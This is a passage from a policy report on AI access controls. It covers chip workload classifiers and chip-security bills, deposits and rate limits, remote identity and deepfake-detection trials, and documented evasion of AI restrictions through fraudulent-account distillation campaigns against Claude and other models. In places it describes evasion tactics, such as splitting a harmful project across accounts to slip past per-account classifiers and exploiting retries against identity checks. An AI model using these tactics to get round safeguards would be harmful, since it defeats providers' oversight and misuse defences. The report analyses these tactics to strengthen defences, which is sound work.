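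Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the classifier correctly told training from other work 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The hardest disguises to detect came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked. The classifier caught 43–87% of these when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. That is encouraging because large training runs always use many chips, but the tests used at most eight chips at a time and a frontier run uses thousands.

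These results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer renting chips has little chance to alter them, but a data centre's owner could, unless the chips protect the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a separate probe to record electrical signals. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. This method doesn't rely on what the owner's software reports, but somebody still has to install the probe.

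Error rates of a few percent are a problem for a busy provider. In 10,000 checks on customers who aren't training anything, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 306 false alarms. Training is also usually legal, so a provider that finds a real training run still has to work out whether it is large enough to matter, and then who is behind it.

Controls on chips are at very different stages, as Ansari's ratings show:

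| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Billing and hardware records | Usable now |
| Recognising training runs | Usable now if the operator cooperates; needs more engineering to withstand disguises |
| Location checks in software | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
| Tamper-resistant location checks in hardware | Needs research and development |
| Metering or an off-switch on the chip | Needs research and development |
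| Limits on how fast chips can exchange data | Speculative |

The last of these may be out of date before anyone builds it. Slow connections would make it harder to combine chips for a big training run, but startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

### The chip bills in Congress

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* says the bill requires the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips that the US exports. The version the committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to do so. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose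 between several methods, including timed messages and periodic visits. Rehman sensibly objects that visits have to be unpredictable, since a smuggler who expects inspectors can prepare for them.

The bill doesn't call for limits on use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause about features that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund argues that the bill forbids these features, but the quoted wording shows only that the bill doesn't require them.

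Chipmakers have argued that even location checks may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill containing them, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that the bill doesn't fit how companies make, deploy and move chips.

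Three related bills were also before Congress in November. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, while the Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Remote Access Security Act covers who uses a chip, wherever the chip is. Republicans hoped to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-November, none of the four was law.

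### Making abuse expensive

An AI company could also let anyone sign up but ask each new customer for a refundable deposit, which it would keep if it banned the account for breaking the rules.

Without checking anyone's identity, a company could require a $100 deposit for each account and return it after six months. At 5% interest, this costs an honest customer about $2.50. Someone who opens 2,000 accounts and loses them all forfeits $200,000, which is 40 times as much per account.

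But the company can keep the deposit only if it catches the abuser. If it detects one abusive account in five, a $100 deposit creates an expected loss of $20 per account, and an operator who expects to make $30 from each will continue. A larger deposit would deter that operator but also put off students and people in poorer countries. It would hardly deter a government, or a person who wants help with a weapon and doesn't care about the money.

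Prepayment has the more modest purpose of stopping customers from running up a large bill and disappearing. The company can wait for the payment to clear before it provides much service. Deposits and prepayment both usually involve a bank or card issuer that knows the payer's name, so the AI company benefits from that institution's identity check even if it doesn't need the name itself.

Companies can also give new accounts low usage limits and raise them slowly if nothing goes wrong. If a new account can make 100 requests a day in its first month, or 3,000 in 30 days, an operator who wants a million answers that month needs 334 accounts, and each one gives the company a chance to notice that they are connected. These limits help against abuse that depends on volume, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a dozen dangerous answers.

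Slow growth also hampers honest businesses. A startup whose product suddenly becomes popular can't wait six months for enough capacity, so it will ask for an exception. The AI company will then want to know what the startup does and who owns it. Under this system, customers who stay small can remain fairly anonymous while large ones have to identify themselves, which is roughly the division that compute checks are meant to produce.

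### Stopping harm after the model has answered

Some harmful projects need more than a model's advice. Someone trying to make a virus also needs physical materials, which may include made-to-order DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and hold any match for human review. This screening works no matter which model the customer used, including one downloaded from the internet, or whether they used one at all.

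A customer refused by one supplier can go to another that doesn't screen orders, so there is a strong case for requiring screening by law. Screening the sequence alone isn't enough, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order the same sequence as an attacker. US guidance from 2023 therefore recommends that suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. After a match, the supplier has to find out whether the laboratory exists, whether the person ordering works there and whether the order fits its research. A forger can attack each of those steps, but only a small share of customers need such careful checks.

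Identity checks are easier to do without when the threat is an attack on a software flaw. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, nobody can exploit it on their machines, whether the attacker has Mythos, an open-weight model or no AI at all. AI companies can help by finding flaws and paying for repairs. Attackers may still exploit a flaw between its discovery and the last installation of the fix. Publishing a fix can show them where the flaw was, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

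Defenders need capable models to find the flaws before attackers do, so AI companies using this approach still have to decide which defenders get those models early. Once the flaws are fixed, everybody is protected from them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly for this kind of defence in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, it makes sense to put more effort into measures such as preparing hospitals to survive a cyberattack, because no access control will keep dangerous capabilities from everyone forever.

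The difficulty is that institutions' defences may lag behind if institutions change slowly while AI improves quickly. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers remains vulnerable during that time, even if the new ones will be safe. Access controls can give institutions some of the time they need, so the two approaches are largely compatible, though they compete for money and attention.

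### The banned user who comes back

The main objection to controls that do not identify users is that a company cannot ban a person it has not identified. It can close an account that broke the rules, but the user can open another. A deposit makes this more expensive and a low starting limit makes it slower, but a patient user with money can still do it.

Without lasting identifiers, a user can also divide harmful work among accounts so that each part looks innocent. Suppose a project needs 30 answers, and a classifier can detect its purpose from any ten of them. The project would fail if the user ran it from one account. But if the user splits it evenly among four accounts, each receives at most eight answers, and a classifier that checks each account separately won't detect it.

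Supporters of behavioural controls reply that a company can link the accounts without knowing anyone's name. The returning user may use the same device or payment card, or resume the same unfinished project. This is a good answer for large operations, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of accounts. An operator with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs. If each pair has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake that links the two accounts, the operator would make about 500 such mistakes. Somebody with four accounts has only six pairs, and a 0.6% chance of making even one.

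So linking accounts works best against mass abuse and worst against a careful individual. A company may not need names to stop thousands of fake accounts. To stop one person seeking help with a biological weapon, it has to rely mostly on the classifier detecting the dangerous request, or on the model being unable to answer it.

Linking activity across companies is harder still. If someone splits a project between two AI companies, neither can connect the halves unless they share data about their users, and the more they share, the more they learn about people who have nothing to do with the project. Even within one company, linking requires permanently analysing every customer's habits, and some people would rather show a passport once than accept that.

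The company will also sometimes link the wrong people. If it bans a student because another user on the same campus network broke the rules, the student has to prove they are a different person, and the obvious way is to show an identity document. Anthropic's occasional ID checks on Claude fit this pattern. A company can use behaviour to choose whom to question, and documents to help settle some of the cases. Most users then never have to show ID, but the few it asks include the people most likely to forge it. An anonymous credential that limits each person to one account could settle some of these disputes without a name.

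Linking accounts after an attack may show investigators that one operator ran six of them, but they still need payment or network records to identify that operator.

### When attacker and defender ask the same thing

A second objection is the problem that led AI companies to verify security researchers: a defender and an attacker can send the same request.

Existing classifiers make more mistakes on expert work. Sharma and colleagues found that theirs wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in a standard chemistry test but 26.05% in a much harder one. At the higher rate, a chemist with ten hard questions would have about a 5% chance of asking them all without interruption, if the errors were independent. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the problem should disappear as classifiers improve, but no classifier can tell two identical requests apart.

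A company that doesn't ask who the user is can refuse both attackers and defenders, which hurts defenders, or help both. It can also look for context in the conversation, but an attacker can write a convincing story about an authorised test.

In cybersecurity, an AI company can sometimes check permission instead of identity. Before helping to attack a website, it could give the user a code to put on that site. Website owners already do something similar when they apply for the certificates that secure their connections. The company would learn that the user controls the site without learning the user's name. An attacker who had already broken in could also pass this check, but would have less need for help getting in.

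This doesn't work for software that people can copy. A volunteer looking for flaws in a widely used program can download it and test it on their own computer, where they control everything. An attacker can do the same and will find the same flaw.

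## Can remote checks still tell a real person from a generated one?

Companies that open restricted models to verified people assume that a remote check stops most impostors. Supporters of cryptographic proof think photographs and video are no longer reliable enough for this. Laboratory trials and criminal cases give each side some support. The best commercial systems caught almost every forgery in US government tests, but most of the document systems in the same trials fell short. Fraudsters have also used face-swapping software to open dozens of bank accounts. No reliable public figure yet exists for how often such fraud succeeds.

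Published numbers mix up attempts, detections and successes. A firm that sells identity checks can count the attempts it detected but not the ones it missed. Police and courts mostly see the successes. A false acceptance rate, which is successes divided by attempts, usually has to come from a controlled test, because only the testers know which images are fake.

### Forged documents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of trials at a test facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that in the first round, testers used several kinds of smartphone to try 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS did not release detailed results, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST built that figure into its guidelines. The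 10% ceiling therefore comes from a product trial, not from an estimate of how much fraud a bank or an AI company can tolerate.

The second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, ended in January 2026 and produced more detailed results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard. One accepted 13.8% of forgeries while refusing only 0.6% of genuine documents. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document. Such an odd result is probably due more to a faulty set-up than to skilful forgery.

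The best system belongs to Microblink, which reports that the system accepted 0.88% of forgeries and refused 3.15% of genuine documents. It would let through about one-sixteenth as many of these forgeries as the system with the 13.8% rate. DHS did not name the vendors in its results, so buyers have to rely on vendors to identify themselves, and those with bad results have little reason to do so.

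It is unclear how far these rates apply to documents outside the test. Microblink (2026) describes a test of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. The forgeries came through a laboratory run by DHS investigators, so they are a reasonable sample of fake cards, but not necessarily of the pictures that image generators now produce. Someone who generates a picture of a licence has to print it, show it on a screen or inject the file. Printing it or showing it on a screen leaves traces that software can look for, such as the dot pattern of a display, but an injected file may have none of these traces.

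In *PAD-ID Card 2025*, a competition at the IJCB biometrics conference, entrants tried to detect attacks on systems that read identity cards remotely. Biometric Update reported that the results showed fake documents remain hard to detect.

### Matching the face to the document

Comparing a selfie with a document portrait works much better, at least against strangers. DHS tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 met every minimum standard.

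The systems did worse when the impostor resembled the cardholder. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system wrongly matched demographically similar people 11 times as often as random pairs, and only seven of the 16 systems kept this error acceptably low. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matches one random stranger in 10,000 would wrongly match about one demographically similar person in 900. A fraudster with many stolen documents could look for one whose owner resembles him.

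Face-swapping software makes that search unnecessary. It produces a face that resembles the portrait on whatever document the fraudster has, so even a comparison program that works perfectly will accept a good swap. Only the liveness check and the checks on where the image came from can expose it.

### Masks, printouts and screens

Active liveness checks ask the applicant to do something, such as blink, while passive ones judge the image or video alone. In the first DHS round, testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped them all. The median system missed 2% of the attacks that used screens and printouts, but one missed 88%.

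The second round gave similarly mixed results. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems, but only one of 12 passive ones, met the minimum standard for missed attacks. The passive system that met it missed 1.7% of attacks, and one active system missed none. The NIST guidelines allow up to 7%.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a larger NIST test of passive software, covering 82 algorithms and about 20,000 attack images of nine types. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, the best algorithms missed none of the flexible silicone masks and none of the ordinary printouts and screens. On another type of attack, which NIST has kept secret, even the best algorithm missed 13%. Cutting that to 1% would have meant rejecting at least 20% of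 honest users. The 13% matters more than the perfect results on other attacks because an attacker will choose whatever method works best.

The printout test also shows how such software can go wrong. Most of the attack pictures showed the edge of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it. When the testers zoomed in until only the face remained, every algorithm did worse, some much worse. These algorithms had apparently learned to detect hands and edges as well as signs of a false face.

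Results also depend on how people take their selfies. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial systems that their vendors had set to refuse 1% of honest users. Only one system kept mistaken refusals below 3% in dim light, in office light and when an app took the picture automatically. Howard and colleagues did not measure missed attacks, but their results are a reason to doubt that any laboratory rate will hold in a badly lit home.

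### Injected video and unfamiliar generators

The DHS and NIST liveness trials tested presentation attacks, in which the fake is shown to the camera, and Ngan and colleagues explicitly exclude injection attacks. Quoted in Biometric Update, Allgrove, of the biometrics testing company Ingenium, calls defences against presentation attacks "fairly mature" and describes injection as the newer danger. If that is right, the best public measurements cover the problem the industry has come closest to solving.

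Software can also examine the images themselves for signs of AI generation. Developers train such a detector on many genuine and fake images until it can tell them apart. The detector relies on whatever differences are easiest to measure in those examples, which might be a faint repeating pattern from the way one generator enlarges images, or a seam where a swapped face meets the neck. A newer generator may leave neither trace, and the detector may then rate its fakes as genuine with high confidence. Compression makes detection even harder because it removes faint traces and adds patterns of its own.

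NIST's *GenAI* project, which is running an evaluation of deepfake detectors in 2026, states that the performance of current detectors falls by 45–50% between academic tests and real use. That fall is from a high starting point, so it doesn't mean that detectors miss half of all fakes.

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that it matches both of them. NIST's *FATE MORPH* project has tested software designed to detect morphs, and in August 2025 NIST published guidance on using such software. At best, software that examines a single photograph catches nearly all morphs made by a program whose output it was trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. At the same false-alarm rate, it can catch fewer than 40% of morphs made by an unfamiliar program.

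Vendors can retrain a detector once they have collected examples from a new generator. A detector's miss rate therefore changes from month to month and is probably highest just after a better generator comes out. A certificate from last year is weak evidence of the miss rate during that period.

### Cloned voices

The remote checks that AI companies use for sign-up rely on documents and faces, so a cloned voice does little to help a false applicant pass them. Voice cloning matters more when someone phones a support desk to recover an account, or when a company calls an employer to ask whether an applicant works there.

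People are poor at recognising cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Asked whether a voice was real or generated, they recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A support worker taking routine calls may do worse, because they are not listening for fakes.

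A company can avoid having to judge a voice by ear if it hangs up and calls back on a number it already had. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* recommends this because it works however good the voice clone is. Brightside sells training against phone scams, but the argument doesn't depend on its data. As with company papers, the number must not come from the applicant. Calling back doesn't help against a front company whose own staff answer the phone.

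### What happened at the banks

Banks have used remote checks on a large scale for years, so most of the evidence about real fraud comes from them. In the best-documented case, a man opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and he submitted doctored images of his own face. He took some of the documents from social media and got others from people who sent copies of their papers when they answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam.

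The scheme collapsed after one application paired a woman's document with a man's selfie, leading the bank to investigate and find the rest. The defendant said he knew nothing about deepfakes and had only photographed himself for a job making TikTok videos, but several of the images and documents were on his phone. According to Brightside, the Amsterdam District Court sentenced him in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (van Dijke, 2026) also reports a sentence of two and a half years and almost 50 accounts.

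The case shows that one person could get past a major bank's check dozens of times. We can't calculate his success rate, because the 46 accounts are only the successful applications and we don't know how many failed. It is also unclear whether he injected the images or uploaded them in some other way. Brightside argues that the bank's process tested whether two faces matched but did little to test whether a live person was present. If so, the case is evidence against weak remote checks, but we can learn less from it about checks with good liveness and injection detection.

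In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 identity cards, all reported lost, to apply for 44 bank accounts. According to the police account in the AI Incident Database, the group merged a member's facial features with the cardholder's and uploaded a matching selfie. Thirty of the 44 applications (68%) succeeded. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reports that the group laundered more than HK$1 million (about US$129,000) through the accounts.

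A success rate of 68% is high, but it probably overstates how often such fraud succeeds, because police are more likely to investigate a group that succeeded than one that every bank turned away. The figures also come from allegations against one group at particular banks, and the 44 applications were not independent.

An earlier Hong Kong case suggests that a fraudster who passes the face check can still fail to get a loan. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 accounts and make up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders granted four, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders normally look at income and credit history as well, which may explain why so few applications succeeded. In October 2025, police announced 22 more arrests over altered identity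 cards and selfies in a case involving more than HK$190 million, SCMP reports, but they didn't say how many applications had failed.

US officials have described a rise in suspected deepfake fraud but have not measured it. FinCEN (2024) issued an alert about such fraud that November. RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media spurs FinCEN* (2024) summarises the finding that banks had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially fraudulent identity documents. Because these reports record suspicions, their number can rise because fraud is increasing, staff have learned to look for it, or an alert has asked them to report it.

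Security companies publish the most dramatic numbers. Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts on a single institution in 2025. iProov (2026) claims that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740% in 2025. Both companies sell protection against this kind of fraud and benefit when customers worry about it. Their numbers could still be accurate, but a rise in detections may partly reflect a better detector or more customers.

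Even an accurate count of caught attempts doesn't show how well a check works, because it leaves out the attempts that got through. If an institution's defences caught 8,065 attempts and that was 99% of the total, about 81 others got through. If it was half, another 8,065 did.

### A hundred tries

A remote attacker with a low success rate per attempt can still get through by trying many times. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey, points out that people can attack an online check in private, at low cost and repeatedly. If a check accepts a share p of fraudulent attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

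Three of the rates below come from document systems in the second DHS round, and the 1% is for comparison:

| False acceptance rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (the best system) | 2.6% | 8.5% | 59% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5.7% (the second-best) | 16% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 13.8% | 36% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

Limiting retries helps a great deal if the limit applies to the attacker himself, but does little if it applies only to an email address. With three attempts allowed, an attacker with a 1% chance of passing each attempt has a 3% chance overall. To make 100 attempts, he has to appear as 34 different applicants, each with a new document and probably a new device and phone number. He can also apply to other companies. If ten AI companies each allow three attempts, he gets 30 in total and a 26% chance of getting into at least one.

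Companies can also link attempts that come from the same person. Suppose that after each failure there is a 20% chance that the company recognises the attacker's device, network or face and blocks all further attempts. He reaches a second attempt only if he fails the first and goes unrecognised, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.80, or 79.2%. Even with unlimited attempts, his total chance of being accepted is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.792), or 4.8%. If the company recognises him only 5% of the time, his chance rises to 17%. Even fairly poor linking therefore helps more here than cutting the false acceptance rate from 1% to 0.88%.

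The assumption of independence is the weak point in all this, because software tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. If a check always accepts one of 100 styles of forgery and always catches the other 99, its measured false acceptance rate is 1% when testers use all the styles equally. An attacker who keeps submitting the same style will probably never succeed, but one who tries all 100 is certain to, and can then use the style that worked for every later account. This may partly explain how the ABN AMRO fraudster managed to open 46 accounts.

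### Which defences have shown an effect?

Combining detectors is one of the few improvements supported by good public test results. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination did better than the best single algorithm in every category of impersonation attack. Many algorithms also did better with a video than with a single picture. Both changes would cost little for a provider that already collects video, but this test too covered only attacks in front of the camera.

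Device integrity checks try to confirm that the applicant is using an unmodified phone, a genuine copy of the app and a real camera. They should stop simple injection attacks, such as a program that pretends to be a webcam. Allgrove explains that an attacker can insert images before they reach the app, inside it or after they leave it, so a check on the phone covers only part of the route. He adds that most injection attacks target Android devices, though Apple's are vulnerable too. These checks are harder to run when applicants use a web browser on a laptop, and a company that insists on a phone app will lose some of those applicants.

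Biometric Update's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) recommends injection detection alongside liveness checks. Laboratories can now test injection detectors against a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, which iProov welcomes as a replacement for vendors' own claims. This is real progress, but a certificate is less informative than a miss rate, the share of attacks a detector fails to catch. There seems to be no public comparison of injection detectors like the one DHS made for liveness systems.

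All the cards in the 2025 Hong Kong case were on record as lost, so checking them against the issuer's up-to-date list of lost cards should have exposed them, however good the faces were. A lookup that returned the official portrait would also reveal any change to the picture on the card. But SCMP quotes Francis Fong, of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, as saying that the banks have no way to verify everyone's face because they don't hold the data. A liveness check may not help at all, because a fraudster who has blended his own features into the card's portrait can present his own living face.

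A list of lost documents would have helped less in the Netherlands, because some victims had only sent copies of their papers and presumably still had the originals, so they had no loss to report. The official portrait wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the fraudster had altered his selfie to resemble it. But a phone can't read a passport's chip from a picture, so requiring the chip's signed data would have stopped him wherever he lacked the document itself.

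Human review has a mixed record. According to Brightside, a person noticed the man's face beside the woman's document after the software had accepted the pair, but the system as a whole did poorly because the man had already opened many accounts. Reviewers can catch absurd combinations that software misses. There is less reason to expect them to spot a well-made fake by eye, and a provider with thousands of applications a day can't have someone study each one.

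### Which assurance levels still hold

This evidence most clearly undermines checks that rely on one photographed document and a selfie, which reach IAL1 at best. The banks in these cases were not working to NIST's levels, so the comparison is approximate. NIST did not design IAL1 to stop targeted fraud with stolen documents. IAL1 checks may still make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they are weak protection for a model that one impostor could use to do serious harm.

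Whether IAL2 still limits basic forgery and the use of stolen documents depends on how a provider meets it. Asking for a second photographed document adds little if the same software can forge both. Reading a passport chip keeps the document check sound regardless of what image generators can do. The face check still depends on detecting injected video, and public data don't show how often providers fail to detect it. Remote IAL2 is therefore unproven against a capable attacker with good software, but that doesn't mean it has failed.

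None of this evidence undermines IAL3, because the frauds all took place remotely and IAL3 requires applicants to appear on site. In-person checks have other weaknesses, such as bribery, but better image generators don't make those weaknesses worse.

A better trial could settle much of the disagreement about IAL2. It would test complete services, including record lookups and human reviewers, rather than separate pieces of software. Testers would inject fakes from generators that the vendors had not trained on, and would keep trying for weeks, as a criminal would. DHS or NIST could then publish the share of attackers who got in at least once and the share of attempts that succeeded. The trial would also need rules, set in advance, for counting images that a system can't process. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) defines separate rates for documents that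 a system fails to capture and for those it fails to read, because a vendor that leaves such cases out can make its error rates look better than they are.

The number of test attacks needed is manageable. If 300 independent attacks all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the actual false acceptance rate for that kind of attack is below 1%. They would need another 300 attacks for each new generator, and would have to repeat the tests as generators improve.

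A second study could look for impostors among customers a company has already accepted. The company could pick 3,000 of them at random and check them again in person or by reading a passport chip. If all 3,000 proved genuine, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one account in 1,000 was false. Impostors won't turn up for the second check, though, so someone would have to track down every customer who stayed away and separate the frauds from the people who had lost interest.

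## How restrictions on AI access have been evaded in practice

People known to have evaded AI restrictions mostly did so by opening accounts in bulk, buying access from resellers, stealing logins or setting up companies to buy chips for somebody else. Face swaps, which fraudsters have used to open dozens of bank accounts, were less common. In many of these cases, nobody had asked for a passport or a selfie. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, security firms and prosecutors, who describe what they caught but often leave out how people got each account past sign-up.

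### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The largest known cases involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil companies' models for research, as the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. Anthropic objects when competitors distil Claude without permission. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

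Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale. It counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Accused company | Exchanges | What Anthropic cites as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
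| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses and heard from other companies that had seen the same operators on their own platforms. It does not mention any identity documents among its evidence. It identified its customers from traces they left while using the service, after they had opened accounts.

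Anthropic doesn't explain what made the accounts fraudulent. Some may have belonged to invented people and others to real people who lied about where they were or whom they worked for. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, two months after this report. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that until then an ordinary account required a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Most of the 24,000 accounts probably never faced a document or face check, so they are poor evidence about whether those checks work.

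Anthropic names educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes that evaders exploited most, and it has since tightened verification for all three. Applicants for these accounts have to show that they qualify, for example as a student or a new company, and an evader can lie about that while giving a real name. A generated face wouldn't help with such a lie, but a generated enrolment letter or company website might. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone used either.

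In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) cites a letter dated 10 June in which Anthropic describes more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic attributes them to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. The average over those 45 days is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. The traffic was probably uneven, but at that average a usage limit on each account does little against an operator with so many accounts.

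By then Anthropic had started its ID checks, but only for a small number of suspicious cases, and many of the accounts may have been opened before the checks began. This campaign therefore also provides little evidence about forgery.

All these figures come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report from October 2026, adds up the accounts in the two disclosures to get roughly 49,000 and calls the numbers allegations that nobody has independently verified.

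### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. The US agencies believe the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the model developers' own APIs, through cloud providers and through aggregators, which offer many models in one place and can hide who sent a request. They also used unofficial resellers and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory singles out StepFun for pooling employees' accounts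 and spreading the work across them. A face check would have passed these employees if they signed up under their own names.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions to AI companies, and stricter identity checks are not among them:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance a new account that uses its full allowance at once
- subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data
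- share intelligence with other AI companies, cloud providers and aggregators.

The agencies' longer list of mitigations includes rate limits and access controls, according to SecureWorld. Access controls could cover identity checks, but the agencies emphasize what accounts do.

Altering answers is the most contentious of the three recommendations. The agencies don't want suspected distillers to be told about the changes, because the distillers could then look for a way round them. SecureWorld points out that a legitimate business with heavy usage may now wonder whether it is getting worse answers too. Identity checks could help here, though the agencies don't emphasise this, because a company that knows who its heavy users are can more easily rule out distillation and avoid altering their answers.

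Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind, in which case their dates are wrong. The inconsistency is a reason to be careful with the advisory's specifics, but it doesn't undermine the general accusation, which partly matches what Anthropic had already reported.

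The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them. Anthropic had earlier said it had no evidence of direct government coordination, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

### What China and the sceptics reply

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and a smear (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A commerce ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the US of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

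The charge of a double standard has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that US AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers for allegedly training models on their work illegally. But defending distillation in general doesn't address the complaint that the companies accused of it used false accounts. The think tank CNAS (2026) counts distillation as "adversarial" only if it involves unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, which can mean getting round technical, contractual, geographic or identity-verification controls.

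Some American critics accept the complaint but object to the term "distillation attack". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* agrees that some Chinese labs are hacking or jailbreaking APIs and that the US should stop them, but warns that the term will taint a technique that academics and businesses depend on. There is also a dispute about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' AI development. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering progress and cautions that benchmark scores can't separate it from gains due to distillation.

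These disputes matter a great deal for policy towards China but less for judging identity checks, because most critics don't deny that somebody ran a very large number of accounts in breach of Anthropic's rules.

### The reseller market

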